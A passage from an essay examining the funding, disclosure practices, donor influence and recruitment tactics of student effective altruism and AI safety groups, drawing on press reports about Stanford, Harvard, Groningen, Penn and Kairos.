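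The comparison with malaria is awkward for an EA club because the club teaches students to make such comparisons. A safety group that doesn't teach EA hasn't broken its own rules by renting an office, but its donor still has to explain why the money wouldn't do more good elsewhere. Trevor Levin, who was a co-president of Harvard's university-wide EA group, compared the spending to what companies pay to recruit staff. He said that some problems, including AI safety, needed people more than money. Spending a few thousand dollars on things like dinners to interest a promising researcher seems worthwhile if you think AI could kill everyone, but wasteful if you doubt it.

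It is also unclear whether the money achieves what the donor wants. By Levin's own estimate, retreats could speed up people's acceptance of EA principles by as much as 100 times. Davies wrote that making the safety team's office fun and convenient had improved the team's programs, social events and sense of community. MIT's group, which had no office, lost more of its participants. But this comparison covers only two groups over one semester, so it can't show that the office caused the difference, and a free classroom with a good whiteboard might have worked nearly as well.

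The safety team had 35 members in March 2023, so its $250,000 grant came to about $7,100 per member, or $2,900 if you include the 50 or so students in its fellowship. Part of the grant was a one-time payment for refurbishment, but it was still lavish by the standards of student clubs. The charge of lavish funding is much weaker against other groups. A group with $7,500 a year can pay for food and a weekend trip for its members, but its organizers may still have to print their own posters.

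The $8.9 million office would have been the most extravagant example, but it never opened. CEA signed the lease and began preparing the space. Open Philanthropy then put the grant under review. Levin said that by the spring of 2023, CEA was trying to sublet the building to recover the money. The office was an EA project, though its promoters had promised some meeting space for students.

### Who discloses the money

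There is some evidence that organizers preferred not to draw attention to their donors. When forum members were choosing a name for the $8.9 million office, Levin advised against putting "EA" in it, partly because a nice central office would invite "hypocrisy charges". Mukobi's emails about Stanford's safety group left out its EA origins. Some organizers' reluctance to talk about their stipends is further evidence, though most people don't like discussing their pay.

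But a reporter who asked could find out a good deal about the donors. Open Philanthropy published many of its grants, Levin made his comment on a public forum, and Pollack told two student reporters how she had spent her grant. A freshman at an introductory meeting with free burritos, though, probably wouldn't think to ask who funded the group.

AI Safety Initiative Groningen, a safety group at a Dutch university, discloses more about its funding on its website than most visitors would probably ask. It names Open Philanthropy as its funder, explains how it applied, and quotes the purpose of the grant. It also lists ties between Open Philanthropy and AI companies that a critic might cite. Dustin Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main donor, had invested in Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, for years its chief executive, is married to one of Anthropic's founders. Open Philanthropy had also received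 a seat on OpenAI's board when it made OpenAI a grant. The group thinks these ties exist mostly because people with similar interests tend to meet, but it admits that they could lead to abuses and invites readers to disagree.

The statement doesn't give the amount of the grant, so a reader can't judge whether the group spends too much. It also needs updating, since Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and Open Philanthropy has a new name. It is still a good model, and other groups could copy it in an afternoon. They would only have to add the annual total and a rough breakdown by category, such as food, books and travel.

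Groups that now receive their money from Kairos have more reason to publish such a statement, because a student who sees "funded by Kairos" on a poster may not know what Kairos is or who pays for it. The statement should also name Kairos's major donors.

A campaign called Irreplaceable was more secretive about its funding. Protos' *Effective altruism is back with an 'anti AI' campaign* reports that it was paying organizers $2,000 a week to help coordinate student walkouts at more than 100 colleges in October 2026. Its privacy page named two funds but no donors. Irreplaceable is a protest campaign, not a student safety group, and Protos is a trade publication that clearly dislikes effective altruism. Still, students asked to join a walkout should be able to learn who is paying its organizers.

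### Donors and conclusions

The Groningen group also provides the best public evidence of what a donor required of a safety group. It only had to send Open Philanthropy a report of at least two paragraphs on what it had done, within 30 days of the end of the grant. The students could have spent the whole year reading critics of the extinction argument under those terms.

But a donor doesn't need to control a group that it chose for its interests. The grant was meant to support people who wanted to run student groups on "topics relevant to improving the long-term future". The Groningen organizers say openly that global catastrophic risks are a key priority for them "and therefore Open Philanthropy is inclined to support us financially". An organizer who came to think these risks were negligible would probably have trouble getting another grant, and might not want to apply for one.

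Pay can also affect what people are willing to believe. A student who depends on a stipend for promoting AI safety has a reason not to look hard for objections, even if nobody at the foundation would mind. Edwards and Luby shared a grant at Stanford and still disagreed about rogue AI, but they already had jobs at the university. The end of undergraduate stipends removed much of this pressure, because a student can now change her mind without losing income.

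Kairos has more opportunity to influence what groups do than Open Philanthropy had. A mentor who helps students plan a budget may also suggest which programs to run, and the students know that the mentor's organization provides the money. Most of this advice is probably about ordering food and finding rooms. This influence would become a problem if Kairos refused to pay for a debate with a skeptical professor, or if students assumed it would refuse. There seems to be no public example of either. At Harvard, a recognized club would also have to show that it met the college's autonomy rule.

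By the autumn of 2026 the complaint had spread to national politics. AFP's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) quotes David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, who called EA-linked organizations part of a "Doomer Industrial Complex" pushing for tougher regulation. The head of CEA told AFP he saw the attention as a chance to explain the movement better.

*How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, an article in the student newspaper The Stanford Review, makes a similar accusation. It traces grants, past jobs, romantic relationships and EA forum accounts among people who investigated the Hugging Face break-in or called for slower AI development, and infers a planned campaign from these ties and the timing of events. The article concerns national organizations, not campus clubs, but a reporter could easily apply the same reasoning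 to a club.

Many of these ties would exist even if nobody had planned them. A donor who worries about AI will fund people who already share the worry, and those people will tend to know one another and react to a break-in in similar ways. The Review's most specific evidence is that the Wall Street Journal published an interview with Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic, 18 minutes before he posted his announcement. The timing is good evidence that he had spoken to the newspaper in advance, but not that a donor told him what to think.

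The charge that donors dictate what safety groups conclude is therefore mostly unsupported, but donors do influence which views have a well-funded club to promote them. Kairos gives a new safety group $500 before its organizers have drafted a full budget. Stanford's institute for human-centered AI offered its student groups, including those on bias, up to $500 for a term. Students at a university with one well-funded AI club may come to see that club's main concern as the main concern about AI, even though nobody has told the organizers what to say. Publishing a grant agreement can show that the donor imposed no conditions but doesn't correct this imbalance.

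### Members as recruits

The clearest personal account of this complaint is in *Saving Everyone, Everywhere, Across Space and Time*, an April 2026 feature in 34th Street Magazine, the University of Pennsylvania's student magazine. Crystal Lin, a former co-president of the EA club at the University of Toronto, told the magazine that CEA gave her club "a bunch of grant money" and put her in touch with mentors she found "proselytize-y". The club was only supposed to introduce students to EA's ideas, but she found it hard to do that without implying that they should choose their careers accordingly. She thought the ideas were interesting, but she quit. "I didn't enjoy how instrumental I felt," she said.

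Lin was talking about an EA club, which is separate from Toronto's AI safety group. Most of the feature's other examples also come from outside the safety groups. Samuel Ratnam, for example, attended a Coefficient Giving-funded program for high school students and said its worksheets felt as though they "indoctrinate you into an ideology". He later returned to help run the program and now does alignment research.

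The feature is more closely connected to safety groups at Penn than this suggests. Its main subject is Hazem Hassan, who had revived the university's EA club and appears to be the Hazem who later tried to restart Penn's safety group. He said the EA reason for leading such a club is that persuading other people to do good multiplies your impact. When he asked for help on the EA forum, someone told him that the club could produce "value-aligned, high-agency kids" for the movement. Hassan also hoped the club would be a place to have fun.

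Safety organizers have used similar language. Mukobi illustrated his plan for Stanford's group with a drawing of a tree, in which the soil was the wider student body, the roots were the most promising candidates, and the trunk was a pipeline that would carry them upward. According to the Anchorage Daily News, Open Philanthropy had set out to build a pipeline of young people who would enter top companies and push for change from the inside. A Washington Post story from April 2026, reprinted in the Philadelphia Inquirer as *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, suggests that the strategy worked. It describes former recipients of this support finding work in AI labs, universities, think tanks and the federal government, although it doesn't separate student groups from the donors' other projects.

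Organizers can fairly reply that recruitment is normal on a campus. Consulting firms also buy students dinner, and they are rarely called cults. Levin, who recommended scheduling a "structured vulnerable/emotional thing" at retreats, wrote that the purpose of retreats was to help people live by values they already held, and that this was different from manipulating them. Mukobi told the Post that he understood why some people found the movement cultish. The groups also don't seem especially good at converting people. At British Columbia, participants' average intention to work on AI risk barely rose during the course.

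A student at a consulting firm's dinner knows that the firm is recruiting, but a student who joins a reading group may think that the other members simply enjoy her company. It can be unpleasant to learn that someone has been assessing her potential. An emotional exercise on a retreat makes this worse, because she may tell people things about herself that she wouldn't tell a recruiter. Organizers who want both to build a community and to fill jobs should be open about both aims.

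*The Effective Altruism Trojan Horse at Harvard*, an investigation published in autumn 2026 by the conservative student magazine The Harvard Salient, goes much further, accusing effective altruism (EA) organizations of paying recent graduates to pose as students, attend classes and convert undergraduates. Most of the evidence concerns Harvard's EA club and the Network for EA Support and Training (NEST). Two of NEST's founders advise the club.

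NEST's co-presidents gave the magazine somewhat different answers. Sarah Bluhm said that NEST only offered advice and resources, that students chose their own officers and programs, and that attending classes wasn't part of any NEST job. Matt Reardon said that its community builders might also arrange speakers, organize food and meet students individually, and he didn't object to their attending classes where they were welcome. The Salient calls this double-speak. The answers are compatible if the students decide on an event and NEST helps run it, but Reardon described more involvement than most people would call "advice". Neither answer supports the claim that anyone pretends to be a student.

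The magazine's treatment of safety groups is weaker. It describes Kairos as an EA organization that helps only students who are completely devoted to EA. As evidence it cites Kairos's funding, its mentors, and its promises of "career opportunities" at leading safety organizations, but none of these benefits is a test of belief. Topaz had also said that Kairos's program was only for groups focused on AI safety or policy, and that EA groups should apply to CEA. A student could accept help from Kairos because she worried about AI and still reject EA.

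Organizers sometimes blur the distinction as well. In August 2026, *College EA Meetups Everywhere*, a post on the popular blog Astral Codex Ten, called for volunteers to host EA meetups with NEST as a sponsor. It said that the movement was "flush with new resources" from people who had made fortunes in AI and needed "talented, value-aligned, motivated people" to put the money to use. It also said that if a college had no EA club, its AI safety group would be a good host. The post is admirably open about its purpose, and it asks existing EA clubs to limit any recruitment pitch to five minutes. But a safety group that accepted the invitation would have little reason to object if the student newspaper then described it as part of EA.

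Professors have commented more on the work being funded than on the funding itself. Brian Berkey, who teaches business ethics at Penn and has supported EA for years, told 34th Street Magazine that existential risks were "rightly" getting more attention. But he thought the movement's shift toward them was terrible for its public image, and feared it would attract only a narrow group of people who wanted to stop AI from killing everyone. Steven Pinker, a faculty adviser to Harvard's EA club, told The Harvard Salient that he hadn't known about its links to NEST. He said he would step down if he thought the club was focused more on longtermism and "AI doomerism" than on effective philanthropy.

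An EA club could lose an adviser this way, but a safety group's adviser presumably knows that the group is about AI. A safety group's problem is that publishing its accounts won't satisfy someone who feels used. Lin left her club even though she knew where its money came from. The application form for an introductory fellowship could say that the organizers hope some participants will go on to work in AI safety, and that those who don't are welcome to keep coming to dinner.
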